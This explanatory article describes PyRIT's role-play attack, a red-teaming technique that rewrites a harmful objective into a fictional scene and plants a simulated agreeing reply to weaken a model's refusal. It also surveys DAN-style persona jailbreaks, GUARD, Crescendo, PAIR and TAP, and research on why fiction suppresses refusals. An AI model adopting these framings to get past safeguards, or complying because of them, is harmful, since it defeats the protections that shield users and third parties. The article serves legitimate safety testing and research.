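# PyRIT's role-play attack: automated fictional framing in AI red teaming

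## Fictional framing and the PyRIT toolkit

The role-play attack is a test in PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), Microsoft's open-source program for finding weaknesses in generative AI systems. The tester states an objective, which is what they will try to get the system to do. The attacker model, a language model the tester controls, rewrites the objective as part of an invented setting, such as a film script or a game. PyRIT then sends the rewritten request to the target, the model or application under test. According to *Single-Turn Attacks*, a page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, the fictional frame is meant to make the target more likely to comply. If the target refuses the plain request but answers the framed one, its safeguards have a gap.

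An attack that opens such a gap is a jailbreak. The word comes from software security, where it means bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions to gain privileges on a system (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Don't Listen To Me*). *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more exact definition for language models. When developers have trained a model to refuse a request P, a jailbreak attack submits a modified request P′ and tries to get an on-topic answer to P, whether or not that answer is accurate. The paper's running example of P is a question about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

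Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner to find faults before an adversary does. The practice is older than generative AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it through the "tiger teams" of computer security, the Red Cell that the CIA created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its later spread through government agencies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes AI red teaming as imitating real attacks on whole systems, and distinguishes it from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on a common dataset, while red teaming takes more human effort and can find kinds of harm that no dataset yet covers.

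### Why a story can undo a refusal

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues argue that many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between these goals, which they call *competing objectives*. The attacker writes a prompt that makes a refusal either break the instructions or be an unlikely continuation of the text. Their role-play example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared prompt that asks ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. DAN gives detailed instructions for the part and asks for replies that open with the character's name, after which a refusal is unlikely. The experimental evidence comes from simpler attacks based on the same principle. One of them told GPT-4 to avoid common refusal phrases. When the researchers reversed the prompt's rules to invite apologies, GPT-4 did not provide restricted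 content for any request in the set.

The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it has never learned to refuse. The clearest example is a request in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Fiction fits this explanation less well. Stories are common, and developers have known of role-play jailbreaks since the first months of ChatGPT, so safety training presumably includes many of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the same two failure modes and places "for research" framings under competing objectives.

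Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, raise the further possibility that models treat their policies as inapplicable inside a virtual frame. They hid harmful procedures in 40 short cyberpunk tales and asked 26 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to analyse the plots. On average, 71.3% of the replies were unsafe. This is evidence that stories still got past the safeguards of late 2025. But the attack relies heavily on the plot analysis, which PyRIT's role-play attack lacks, so the result is weak evidence about PyRIT's own frames.

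It helps to think of a prompt as a goal plus a framing, as *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does: the goal stays the same while the framing varies. What happens inside the model when only the framing changes? Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured this. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and took the average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups. Call this difference *r* for the bare requests and *δ* for the same requests inside a role-play text. The measure

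ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

This ratio (with a tiny constant added to the denominator for stability) gives the share of the original difference that survives. A value near 1 means the story has left the distinction between harmful and harmless about as strong as before, and a value near 0 means little of it remains in that direction.

The researchers computed ρ over the words of the request and over the markers that introduce the model's answer. In successful attacks, the distinction stayed strong over the request but weakened at the markers. When they reversed selected internal changes that the role play had produced, refusals came back, which is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation alone. The pattern held across three model families and four hand-written role-play texts, though the most detailed analysis covers one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

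According to *pyrit.orchestrator.RolePlayOrchestrator*, Microsoft's reference page for the first version of the attack, rephrasing makes the true intent harder for the target to detect. Chowdhury and colleagues found instead that the models still registered the harm, but it influenced their answers less. Their experiments left the harmful request explicit and changed only its context, whereas PyRIT's attacker model rewrites the request itself in milder terms. A PyRIT prompt may well benefit from both effects.

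### From forum prompts to automated role play

Amateurs did the early work on fictional framing. Users shared ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media from its first release, and sites such as Jailbreak Chat collected them. Yu and colleagues gathered 448 of these prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and similar places, leaving out those that forum users had voted down. They classed 141 as role play, which covers both personas and imagined scenes, such as a dialogue between film characters planning a crime. Another 218 asked the model to simulate another AI system, so four in five of the prompts relied on some form of pretence.

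Yu and colleagues also analyzed one prompt that worked on every model they tried, in which the model plays an amoral character. Renaming the characters made little difference. Removing the statements about the character's immorality, or those that forbade refusal, cut the success rate by almost half. In a separate study with 92 participants, people with no experience of jailbreaking also wrote working prompts. These results cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 and are now dated, but they explain why testers took an interest in a method that needed neither expertise nor access to a model's internals.

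In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) estimated that one successful persona attack took one to four hours of manual work. They used GPT-4 to do most of this work. For a request that the target would normally refuse, GPT-4 proposed five characters who would be willing to answer it, then wrote three prompts per character to get the target to play that role. The researchers collected three replies per prompt in each of 43 categories of harm, or 1,935 replies for each model. With GPT-4 also as the target, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48%. The true share was probably higher, since the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful replies in a hand-checked sample. A batch of 45 replies cost less than three dollars and took under ten minutes.

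GUARD, which Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *GUARD*, introduced in February 2024, divided the labour among several attacker-side models, each with a part of its own to play:

- The Translator turns an official guideline into concrete questions that a model should refuse, and writes down the refusal to expect.
- The Generator composes a fictional scenario around the question. Its raw material is 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, which the researchers had cut into fragments and sorted by eight characteristics.
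- The Evaluator measures how closely the target's reply resembles the expected refusal.
- The Optimizer suggests changes to the scenario, and the Generator rewrites it.

The loop runs until the reply's resemblance to a refusal falls below a set threshold. Jin and colleagues reported an average success rate of 82% on models of that time, including Llama-2-7B and ChatGPT. A reply can meet the threshold and still be useless to a criminal, since the threshold measures only resemblance to a refusal. A later version, *GUARD* (2025), presents the system chiefly as a test of whether models follow guidelines. PyRIT's role-play attack is much simpler. It uses one attacker model and takes a ready-made fictional frame from a file.

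### Three things called role play

The term "role play" covers at least three devices, and figures for one do not apply to another. A persona prompt tells the target to be someone, as DAN does. A fictional scene puts the request into a story or game as something a character or the plot needs. With a claimed purpose, the user claims to be a researcher or a teacher, and the request need not involve any fiction.

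Researchers classify personas, imagined scenes and claimed research differently. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) groups personas and supposed research experiments under "pretending". Yu and colleagues group personas with imagined scenes and list claimed research under "disguised intent". In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues separate all three, but they classify games as harmless-looking contexts, like academic research, rather than as fiction.

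A claimed purpose can make models less likely to refuse, even without a story. *DeflectBench* (2026) offers a mild example, since it only tests whether models will write fallacious arguments. Framing affected refusals much more than the choice of claim did. The average refusal rate ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across the 80 claims, but refusals fell almost to zero in all four models when the prompt presented the task as coaching.

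Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.single_turn.role_play* lists four frames: a video game, a movie script, a trivia game and a persuasion script. These are fictional scenes in the sense above, or at least invented settings. The movie-script frame adds a claimed purpose, since the supposed user is a screenwriter who wants accurate details, but it does not give the target a persona. The name "role play" is therefore a little loose here, and results for persona prompts such as DAN are only indirect evidence about this attack.

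### PyRIT and its parts

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for security flaws in older kinds of machine learning. When the team turned to generative systems in 2022, it wrote one-off scripts that grew into PyRIT, which Microsoft released in February 2024. Microsoft already had an automation tool from 2021, Counterfit, but found it unsuited to generative AI. The same prompt can produce different replies, so testers have to repeat each attempt. They also have to look for both harmful content and security flaws, in products that range from bare models to assistants built into other software.

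Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks because a tester can swap one without rebuilding the rest. A dataset supplies objectives and prompt templates. A converter transforms a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or overlaying it on an image, and testers can stack several converters. The target is whatever receives the prompt. A scorer evaluates the reply, memory keeps a record, and an attack coordinates the other components.

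Gandalf, a game by the company Lakera, shows how these components connect in pursuit of a harmless objective. In the game, a chatbot holds a password and is instructed not to reveal it. Microsoft included a Gandalf demonstration in the toolkit's first release, and *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) also uses the game as an example. The attack gives the attacker model the objective of obtaining the password, and the model writes a message to the chatbot, which is the target. A converter may alter the message, for example by translating it into French. The chatbot replies, and the scorer returns a yes-or-no judgment on whether the reply reveals the password. Memory stores the message, the reply and the score.

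If the answer is no, a multi-turn attack returns the reply and the score to the attacker model, which tries something else. Role play is a single-turn attack, so it makes one real request and does not adapt to the reply. In the Gandalf game, its attacker model might write a scene where a gatekeeper must whisper the password to an ally, and the rest of the route would stay the same.

Microsoft has since added a graphical interface to PyRIT for people who prefer to run the attack themselves. PyRIT can also now connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to ordinary web applications.

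### Automation in Microsoft's product tests

By October 2024 the AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the number of products and the growing range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical. PyRIT let the team cover more of those risks and find serious faults faster. It also let them send the same prompt many times to estimate how likely a failure is, which they could not do from a single reply.

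Microsoft's most concrete example, from the 2024 release, is a test of one of its Copilot assistants. The team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This shows a gain in speed, but not how many faults the automated run found that a skilled person would have missed. The account also comes from the company that makes the tool.

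Others have been slower to rely on such software. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automation but did not use the available tools. One objected that some content still needs a human judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft largely agree. They found automatic scoring adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where they called in specialists.

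Their experience does support choosing a technique as simple as storytelling. Basic methods often worked as well as mathematically optimized attacks, and hand-written jailbreaks circulate more widely online than optimized ones. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, they also noticed that the larger models followed instructions better. They suggest that this may make a model easier to jailbreak, which fits the account of competing objectives.

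Microsoft recommends using an attacker model without safety filters, because an ordinary model may refuse to write the test prompt, and then the attempt fails before the target has received anything. This problem persists with newer models. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), the attacker model never stopped refusing in 40 of 48 training runs on a single harmful behaviour, and none of those runs yielded a working attack. Microsoft's own example code calls for a version of GPT-4o whose settings are labelled "unsafe", and Bullwinkel and colleagues mention uncensored versions of GPT-4. They acknowledge the risk that a toolkit with such a model can jailbreak other systems automatically, whoever is running it.

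## How the attack turns an objective into a scene

To run the role-play attack, a tester gives PyRIT a target, an attacker model and a file known as a role-play definition. The file describes one fictional frame. Microsoft's source code requires it to hold exactly three texts, in this order:

- **Rewriting instructions** tell the attacker model how to turn an objective into part of the scene.
- **An opening user message** introduces the fiction to the target.
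- **A simulated reply** agrees to help. The target receives it as though it were its own earlier answer.

PyRIT stops with an error if any of the three is missing or empty, or if the file contains a fourth. The opening and the simulated reply stay the same for every objective, so only the final request changes.

### From objective to request

The attack then runs as follows:

1. PyRIT starts a new conversation and places the opening message and the simulated reply in it.
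2. A converter inserts the objective into the rewriting instructions and sends them to the attacker model, which returns a question that belongs to the scene.
3. Any converters that the tester has added act on that question, for example by translating it.
4. The target receives the opening, the simulated reply and the rewritten question, and answers.
5. If the tester has configured a scorer, it returns true or false for the answer. Without one, PyRIT records the outcome as undetermined.

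In an older version of the code, the rewriting converter always runs before the tester's own converters. If a translation came first, the attacker model would have to build its scene from a translated objective. Microsoft's *pyrit executor attack*, a newer reference page, gives the same outline but describes PyRIT generating the rewritten message during set-up, so the internal order may have changed.

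Microsoft classes the attack as single-turn because the target generates only one answer, although the finished transcript shows two user messages. PyRIT inserts the first message and its reply as ready-made history, and only the second message makes the real request. Microsoft applies the same rule to its other single-turn attacks, some of which put a long invented conversation before one request. In its records, PyRIT labels the inserted reply as simulated and counts one turn.

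The attack plants a reply in which the target appears to agree, so a refusal would contradict the target's last message and be a less natural continuation of the conversation. In its account of Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several real exchanges, Microsoft also reports that models tend to rely on text they have generated themselves. The simulated reply exploits this tendency even though the target didn't write it.

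The technique depends on the target accepting a conversation history from the sender. Many bare models do, but a chat product may keep the history on its own servers and accept only the newest message. For targets without a chat history, PyRIT can put the earlier exchange in the first message. The agreement then appears as part of the user's text, which probably makes it less persuasive.

### What a repeat adds

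By default, PyRIT makes one attempt per objective. The tester can allow retries after a failure. The setting counts only the extra attempts, so a value of 2 permits three in total. Retrying after an unsuccessful answer also requires a scorer, because PyRIT cannot otherwise detect the failure.

After a failed attempt, PyRIT sets the old conversation aside, opens a new one with the same two fixed messages, and runs the original objective through the converters again. This retry loop is in the parent class that role play extends, shown in Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.single_turn.prompt_sending*. The attacker model may write a different scene, but it works from the same instructions and objective, and PyRIT does not tell it about the refusal. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.LLMGenericTextConverter*, the reference page for the rewriting converter, each conversion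 takes only a prompt and its data type, with no input for the target's reply or the score.

Repetition can still help, because both models may produce different text each time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1 and three attempts, this gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%. The increase over 10% comes only from the extra attempts, because the attack does not adapt between them.

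If the success rate per attempt averages 10% across a set of objectives, three attempts will succeed on at most 27% of them under this model. If attempts always succeed on one objective in ten and never on the other nine, the average is still 10%, but three attempts succeed on only 10% of the objectives. Real sets probably fall between these two cases, because some objectives are much harder than others.

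### Five frames and what they ask for

PyRIT's frames differ mainly in what the target must produce. The film-script frame calls for an explanation of how the characters would do something, detailed enough to make the scene realistic. The video-game frame, as its name suggests, moves the request into a game world. The trivia frame calls for an answer, so it should suit facts better than long procedures. The persuasion-script frame calls for what one person might say to persuade another.

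The fifth frame, a written persuasion script, is not in the older source code. It calls for a message that is supposedly a sample for training seminars. Microsoft uses it in a packaged test for scams, where the objectives concern fraudulent material such as phishing emails. The harm here is in the text itself, so a description of how a character might commit fraud would be less useful to the tester than the email.

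Testers can use others besides these five. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques* explains how to register a version of the attack with a chosen definition file, so that a scan can select it by name. PyRIT can also generate an opening conversation for a particular objective by having the attacker model write both sides. This avoids a fixed simulated reply but requires more calls to the model.

### When the scene loses the objective

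Microsoft's June 2026 documentation includes a run of the film-script frame with a fairly mild objective, instructions for picking a lock. The attacker model generated a scene about a master thief who could already open any lock and now wanted to rob a vault. It also generated a question about how the thief would defeat the security measures, get into the safe and avoid the alarms and cameras.

The target accepted the premise and wrote a long plan for a robbery, from the preparation to the getaway. It mentioned ordinary lock picks only to say that vaults have more complex locks. The rewrite had made lock picking part of the character's past, so the prompt no longer called for an explanation of it. A tester who skimmed the transcript might count the detailed criminal plan as a success, even though it didn't answer the original question about lock picking.

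Microsoft ran the example without a scorer. In the older code, the scorer receives the original objective, not the rewritten question, so an accurate scorer would probably have rejected this reply. But the code does not compare the rewritten question with the objective before sending it, so the mistake uses up a full attempt.

Such drift is not inevitable. Microsoft's *Role Play Orchestrator*, the documentation for the first version, used the same frame for two more serious objectives, making an explosive device and disposing of a body, and both rewritten questions kept the central act. The explosives question also asked how to avoid the police, which the tester had not requested, much as the thief's question had added alarms and cameras. Three published examples are too few to show how often drift occurs, but they suggest that a film frame makes requests more like the plot of a crime thriller.

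The explosives example showed another weakness. The target stayed in the story but gave only a general overview and explicitly promised to leave out technical detail. Within the fiction, a model can satisfy the screenwriter's request and still withhold what the tester wanted to see.

A refusal by the attacker model can also distort the result, because neither attack class checks for one. If the model replies with an apology instead of a scene, the attack would apparently send the apology to the target as the next message. The scorer would then record a failure, and the target would look more robust than it is.

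Some objectives do not fit the film frame. In the Gandalf game, the objective is to obtain a real password that the chatbot holds. When asked for a film scene about a stolen password, the chatbot may make one up, because the story doesn't need the real one. The frame is also awkward when the tester wants a finished piece of text, such as an insult or a false news report, because it focuses on how a crime works.

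### Why a frame can weaken a refusal

Although Microsoft intends the rewriting to make an objective look more benign, the film examples don't hide the crime. The characters are thieves and killers, and the opening message explicitly describes them as having no morals. The frame instead changes who supposedly wants the information and why. PyRIT's attack therefore resembles the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues more closely than its stated aim would suggest.

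The researchers took their harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public test sets, and wrote the matching harmless ones by hand. They placed both versions in four professional settings: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise and a historical case study.

Each setting had three removable parts. The persona gave the model an identity, the scenario described the situation in which the request arose, and the suffix came after the request and added a task, rules and instructions for the answer. Keeping or removing each part gives eight combinations. The table shows the results for 457 harmful requests, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, both test sets and the four settings. "Other" covers replies that were neither refusals nor harmful help.

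| Text around the request | Harmful help | Refusal | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

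No part had much effect alone. If their separate effects added up, the complete text would produce harmful help about 36% of the time, less than half the actual rate. The table also lists refusals and harmful help separately. Persona with scenario had almost the same refusal rate as scenario with suffix, but it produced less harmful help and more replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help.

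These figures rely on a language model's judgments, which no human independently checked. Across a larger set that included Qwen3-14B, the judge marked about one label in six as uncertain. In that set, using the scenario and suffix together increased harmful help compared with using either alone, even under the least favourable reading of the uncertain labels. The conclusion that the scenario and suffix strengthen each other is less secure, because it could reverse under that reading.

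PyRIT's film frame gives the target a scenario but no persona, and it adds no suffix of rules after the request. Its closest match in the table is the scenario alone, one of the weaker conditions. The attacker model's questions about specific methods may have some of the same effect as the suffix. The simulated reply, which has no equivalent in the study, may account for the rest. Running the same objectives with and without that reply would show how much it contributes.

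On AdvBench, when the role play had overturned a refusal, ρ (the share of the harm signal that survives the role play) was 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers that introduce the answer. When the model still refused, ρ at those markers was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

Part of the gap between the two positions exists because these models process text from left to right, so a suffix cannot change the model's internal state at the request before it. The difference between overturned and surviving refusals is better evidence because it compares the same position in both groups.

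PyRIT also rewords the request, which the study did not do, so its scenes might weaken the signal there too. The researchers found the same internal pattern with automatically generated prompts modelled on GUARD. When they tried three of these prompts on each of 50 requests, at least one prompt turned a refusal into harmful help for 46% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model.

In two further tests, greater model size reduced harmful help more than explicit reasoning did. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful help for 34.2% of AdvBench requests in the red-team setting and refused 64.8%. Without that setting, it gave harmful help for 2.5%. Qwen3-14B gave harmful help for an average of 91.1% of AdvBench requests across the four settings when it could reason before answering, and 97.4% when it could not.

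To restore refusals without changing the prompt, the researchers added the missing difference to the model's internal state just before the answer began. At the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B again refused every request it had stopped refusing under role play. The method was less reliable elsewhere. On AdvBench, it raised Qwen3-14B's refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points in the red-team setting but by only 0.2 points in the military one. The researchers developed and tested the method on the same requests, so these figures do not measure how well it works on new ones.

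This suggests that developers could defend a model by keeping information about harm influential until the model starts to answer. Training it to recognise more harmful stories may not be enough if it already detects the harm. It is difficult to restore refusals of harmful requests without also making the model refuse harmless ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues used a related edit to counteract the scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B.

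A narrower edit to Llama-3.1-8B looked more promising. The researchers replaced the output of three attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the text. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. But the model had usefully answered only 14.3% of those harmless requests before the edit, so the test provides little evidence about whether such a defence would preserve good answers.

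## Where role play sits among PyRIT's attacks

Role play shares most of its parts with PyRIT's other attacks. The table compares it with eight of them, based on Microsoft's June 2026 documentation and the attacks' default behaviour.

| Attack | Uses an attacker model? | Invents earlier messages? | Adapts to replies? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sending | No | No | No | It sends the objective as written. |
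| Role play | Yes | Yes | No | It rewrites the objective as part of a fictional scene. |
| Context compliance | Yes | Yes | No | It invents an offer of the harmful material, then accepts it. |
| Many-shot | No | Yes | No | It shows the target many examples of a model complying, then makes the request. |
| Skeleton Key | No | No | No | It asks the target to revise its own safety guidelines. |
| Red teaming | Yes | No | Yes | The attacker model talks with the target and chooses each message in light of the last reply. |
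| Crescendo | Yes | No | Yes | It starts with harmless questions and escalates. |
| PAIR | Yes | No | Yes | The attacker model keeps revising one prompt after seeing how the target answered. |
| TAP | Yes | No | Yes | It develops several revisions at once and drops the weak ones. |

Context compliance is the PyRIT attack most similar to role play. Its attacker model writes a harmless-looking question about the topic and a simulated reply that ends by offering exactly what the tester wants. The attack then sends "yes" as its only real message. Role play also plants an agreement, but its simulated reply promises help in general terms, and the user's message makes the request. Running both attacks on the same objectives would give only a rough idea of what the fiction adds to the planted agreement, because the attacks also differ in which speaker states the objective.

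The many-shot attack needs no attacker model because its examples come from a ready-made dataset. In Microsoft's sample run, PyRIT put all the examples into one user message. The attack should therefore work on chat products that keep their own history, where role play must either drop its simulated reply or include it in the user's text.

The attacks in the last four rows can use a refusal to revise the next prompt. If PAIR's first prompt fails, the attacker model receives the reply and tries to improve the prompt, whereas a role-play retry starts again from the same instructions. PAIR and TAP are so similar that Microsoft rebuilt PAIR as a special case of TAP, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. TAP stands for "tree of attacks with pruning", and without branching it makes a single series of revisions, as PAIR does.

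Testers can also combine these methods. Since PyRIT v0.6.0, they have been able to start a red-teaming or Crescendo attack from a prepared conversation, which could be a fictional scene.

### A film director and a talking durian

The "movie director" variant of simulated Crescendo is hard to tell apart from role play. In simulated Crescendo, the attacker model first converses with a stand-in for the target. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.generate_simulated_conversation_async*, the reference page for the function that produces these conversations, the attacker model also plays the stand-in, with instructions to comply. The conversation lasts three turns by default. PyRIT then gives the real target this conversation as history and makes one real request.

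Microsoft describes the director variant as "persona-driven", and its name suggests a user who poses as a film-maker. It would get the same three answers in the table as role play, because it also uses an attacker model, invents earlier messages and does not adapt to the real target. Both attacks use fictional framing, and this overlap is deliberate, since Microsoft's reference page recommends simulated conversations for creating film and video-game scenes. However, role play keeps its two opening messages fixed and varies only the request, while the director variant generates a whole escalating conversation for each objective, so a success rate for one is poor evidence about the other.

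Violent Durian is closer to role play in the everyday sense. Microsoft adapted it from Project Moonshot, another toolkit for testing language models, and describes the adaptation in *Violent Durian attack strategy*. The attacker model plays a malicious talking durian fruit. PyRIT picks a notorious murderer at random from a list, and the durian has to persuade the target to play that person and give criminal advice. In Microsoft's published run, the target refused twice, the second time after the durian complained of hurt feelings and tried again.

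This attack gives the target a persona, unlike PyRIT's film-script frame. But it belongs with red teaming, because the attacker model responds to each refusal and nobody writes the target's lines in advance. The persona is also part of the objective, since the scorer checks whether the target has adopted it, whereas the fiction in the role-play attack is only a means to the objective.

PyRIT's 2026 catalogue therefore lists Violent Durian as a configuration of the red-teaming attack. The `role_play` attack includes neither Violent Durian nor the film director.

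### From orchestrator to technique

Microsoft introduced the attack in v0.6.0 in early 2025 as an orchestrator, which was then PyRIT's name for a component that runs an attack. It appears as RolePlayingOrchestrator in the release notes and as RolePlayOrchestrator on the reference page. It extended the orchestrator for plain prompt sending, so role play built on the simplest attack from the start. The same release added the trivia-game frame as a separate change.

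The v0.6.0 notes do not mention the persuasion script, so it probably came later. It existed by the time Microsoft turned the orchestrator into an attack class, RolePlayAttack.

That change came in v0.10.0, for which Microsoft rewrote large parts of the toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the new structure provided the basis for `pyrit_scan`, a command-line program that runs packaged tests. The release also separated objectives from prompts, which PyRIT had previously stored as the same kind of data. In Microsoft's example, the objective is a request for an offensive joke, and the prompt is a user's story about a late grandmother who used to tell such jokes. Role play depends on this distinction because the target should receive the story while the scorer judges the reply against the plain request.

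By June 2026, role play was also a registered technique. In PyRIT's vocabulary, an attack is the algorithm, and a technique is one configured version of it, saved under a name. The technique doesn't include the objective, so it can run on any dataset. A role-play technique uses one definition file, so a scan that includes it tests one fictional frame, and a target that refuses under the film script might still comply under the trivia game.

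Version 1.0.0 followed on 24 July 2026. *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the toolkit by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that Microsoft renamed strategies as techniques, shortened PromptConverter to Converter and removed support for older interfaces. Users need to migrate scripts and stored results from earlier versions. The review does not mention RolePlayAttack, and PyRIT's page on the Python Package Index, which lists 1.2.1 as the current version, gives no details about it, so it is unclear whether the class remains. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the June documentation describes several single-turn classes as leftovers that Microsoft kept only for compatibility.

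### Does role play need its own class?

A class is a block of code that defines one kind of component. The June documentation on PyRIT's single-turn attacks opens with a warning that many "would be converters or techniques today, not attack classes". Microsoft now wants new single-turn classes only for what a converter, a prepared conversation or an adaptive loop cannot do.

Some attacks clearly fail this test. Flip, for example, disguises a request by reversing its characters and asks the target to decode it. A converter can reverse the characters, and plain prompt sending can then deliver the result. Other attacks only put prepared text in front of the request, and a tester can save that text together with plain prompt sending as a technique. Simulated Crescendo already works this way and has no class of its own, although its preparation is more elaborate than role play's.

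Role play also seems to fail the test, because nothing in its behaviour appears to require a separate algorithm. It sends one prompt, which its parent class already does. A general-purpose converter rewrites the objective, and the opening exchange is an ordinary prepared conversation. A technique can hold both the converter and the messages.

The class is still worth keeping for practical reasons. The rewriting instructions have to match the opening messages, because a trivia question would make little sense after a conversation about a film script. RolePlayAttack loads all three texts from one file and, in the older source code, does not let the tester supply a different opening conversation. If the parts were separate, testers could more easily combine the wrong ones.

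The class also makes results easier to read. PyRIT can label each attempt with the name of its attack class, so role play appears as RolePlayAttack, while simulated Crescendo appears as PromptSendingAttack, the same label as a request without any framing. PyRIT also adds a longer identifier that distinguishes configurations. Testers need it to compare a film frame with a trivia frame, since both are labeled RolePlayAttack.

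Both reasons are about convenience, and a well-designed technique could satisfy them. If Microsoft has removed the class or later does, users can still run the same attack with its instructions, messages and converters. Results from before and after the removal would be comparable as long as those parts and the models stayed the same.

### Which scans include it

Microsoft's *Scenarios* lists ten packaged test campaigns as of June 2026, and role play is available in six:

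- **Rapid response** tests for harmful content such as hate speech, violence and misinformation.
- **Leakage** tests whether the target reveals confidential information.
- **Jailbreak** applies single-turn jailbreaks to a general set of harmful requests.
- **Scam** asks for fraudulent material, with role play as one of three techniques.
- **Adversarial benchmark** compares attacker models by how often their attacks succeed.
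- **Text adaptive** chooses techniques according to their results so far.

Role play and many-shot are the only two techniques in the shared catalogue with the tag "default". A tester who starts a rapid-response or leakage scan without choosing techniques gets just these two. Both also carry the tag "light", so they may have been chosen because they need few resources to run. A default scan therefore includes no attack that adapts to the target's replies, and a model could pass it but still fail against a patient attacker.

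The tags can also be misleading. Microsoft's guide describes many-shot as a single-turn attack, but the catalogue tags it as multi-turn, so a scan restricted to single-turn techniques would include role play but leave out many-shot.

Most scenarios also send the plain request by default as a baseline, so the tester can see whether the target would have answered it anyway. The jailbreak scenario runs the baseline only if the tester asks for it, so when a role-play attack succeeds there without one, the target may have answered even without the fictional framing.

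In the adversarial benchmark, the tester supplies the attacker models and PyRIT runs the same techniques with each. This suits role play because an attacker model can lose the objective when it rewrites a request, as happened when a request about lock picking became a bank-vault robbery. If two attacker models use the same frame against the same target, a difference in their success rates can show how much success depends on the quality of the rewriting. PyRIT runs role play in this scenario by default, on up to eight requests from HarmBench.

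PyRIT's scenario for Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, does not include the role-play attack. Foundry's AI Red Teaming Agent uses PyRIT to run automated tests (Microsoft, 2025), and the matching PyRIT scenario offers 25 strategies. Most of them disguise the text, for example with Morse code, Base64 or look-alike characters, and the others include Crescendo, PAIR and TAP. One strategy is called "jailbreak", and since many well-known jailbreaks use personas, a scan may still include some kind of pretence. That pretence would not come from a second model rewriting the objective for a scene, as it does in the role-play attack.

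The other three scenarios without role play have narrower purposes. One uses only red teaming to test whether the target will write malware, another concerns users in a mental-health crisis, and the third tests encoded text.

### Choosing techniques by their record

An ordinary scenario runs every selected technique on every objective. The adaptive scenario instead uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* gives the rule:

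1. Try techniques that have no record yet.
2. After that, usually choose the technique with the highest success rate so far.
3. With a probability of 0.2, choose a technique at random instead.
4. Stop working on an objective at the first success, or after three attempts by default.

This is called an epsilon-greedy rule, where epsilon is the probability of a random choice. The random choices matter because early results can be unlucky. If role play's first objective is one that no technique could achieve, its record is zero successes in one attempt, and a rule that always favoured the best record would rarely return to it.

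By default, PyRIT keeps one record for the whole run, so a success on a violent objective makes the technique more likely to be selected for a hateful one. This speeds up learning but can mislead if a technique suits only one kind of harm. Testers can keep a separate record for each category of harm instead.

The saving can be large. The default datasets supply up to 28 objectives, four from each of seven categories. Ten techniques on all of them require

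10 × 28 = 280 attack runs,

while three attempts per objective require at most

3 × 28 = 84.

Neither figure includes the baseline. Early successes reduce the second one further. If every attempt had a probability *p* of success, the expected number of attempts per objective would be

1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.3, that is 2.19 attempts, or about 61 runs for 28 objectives.

The comparison assumes that the tester has selected all ten techniques. With the default pair, an ordinary scan needs only 2 × 28 = 56 runs. The adaptive scan tries each technique at most once per objective, so it can't need more than 56, and any saving comes from stopping early. PyRIT also skips techniques that are incompatible with an objective, which can leave fewer to try. In one published run with a limit of five attempts, PyRIT made no more than two on any objective.

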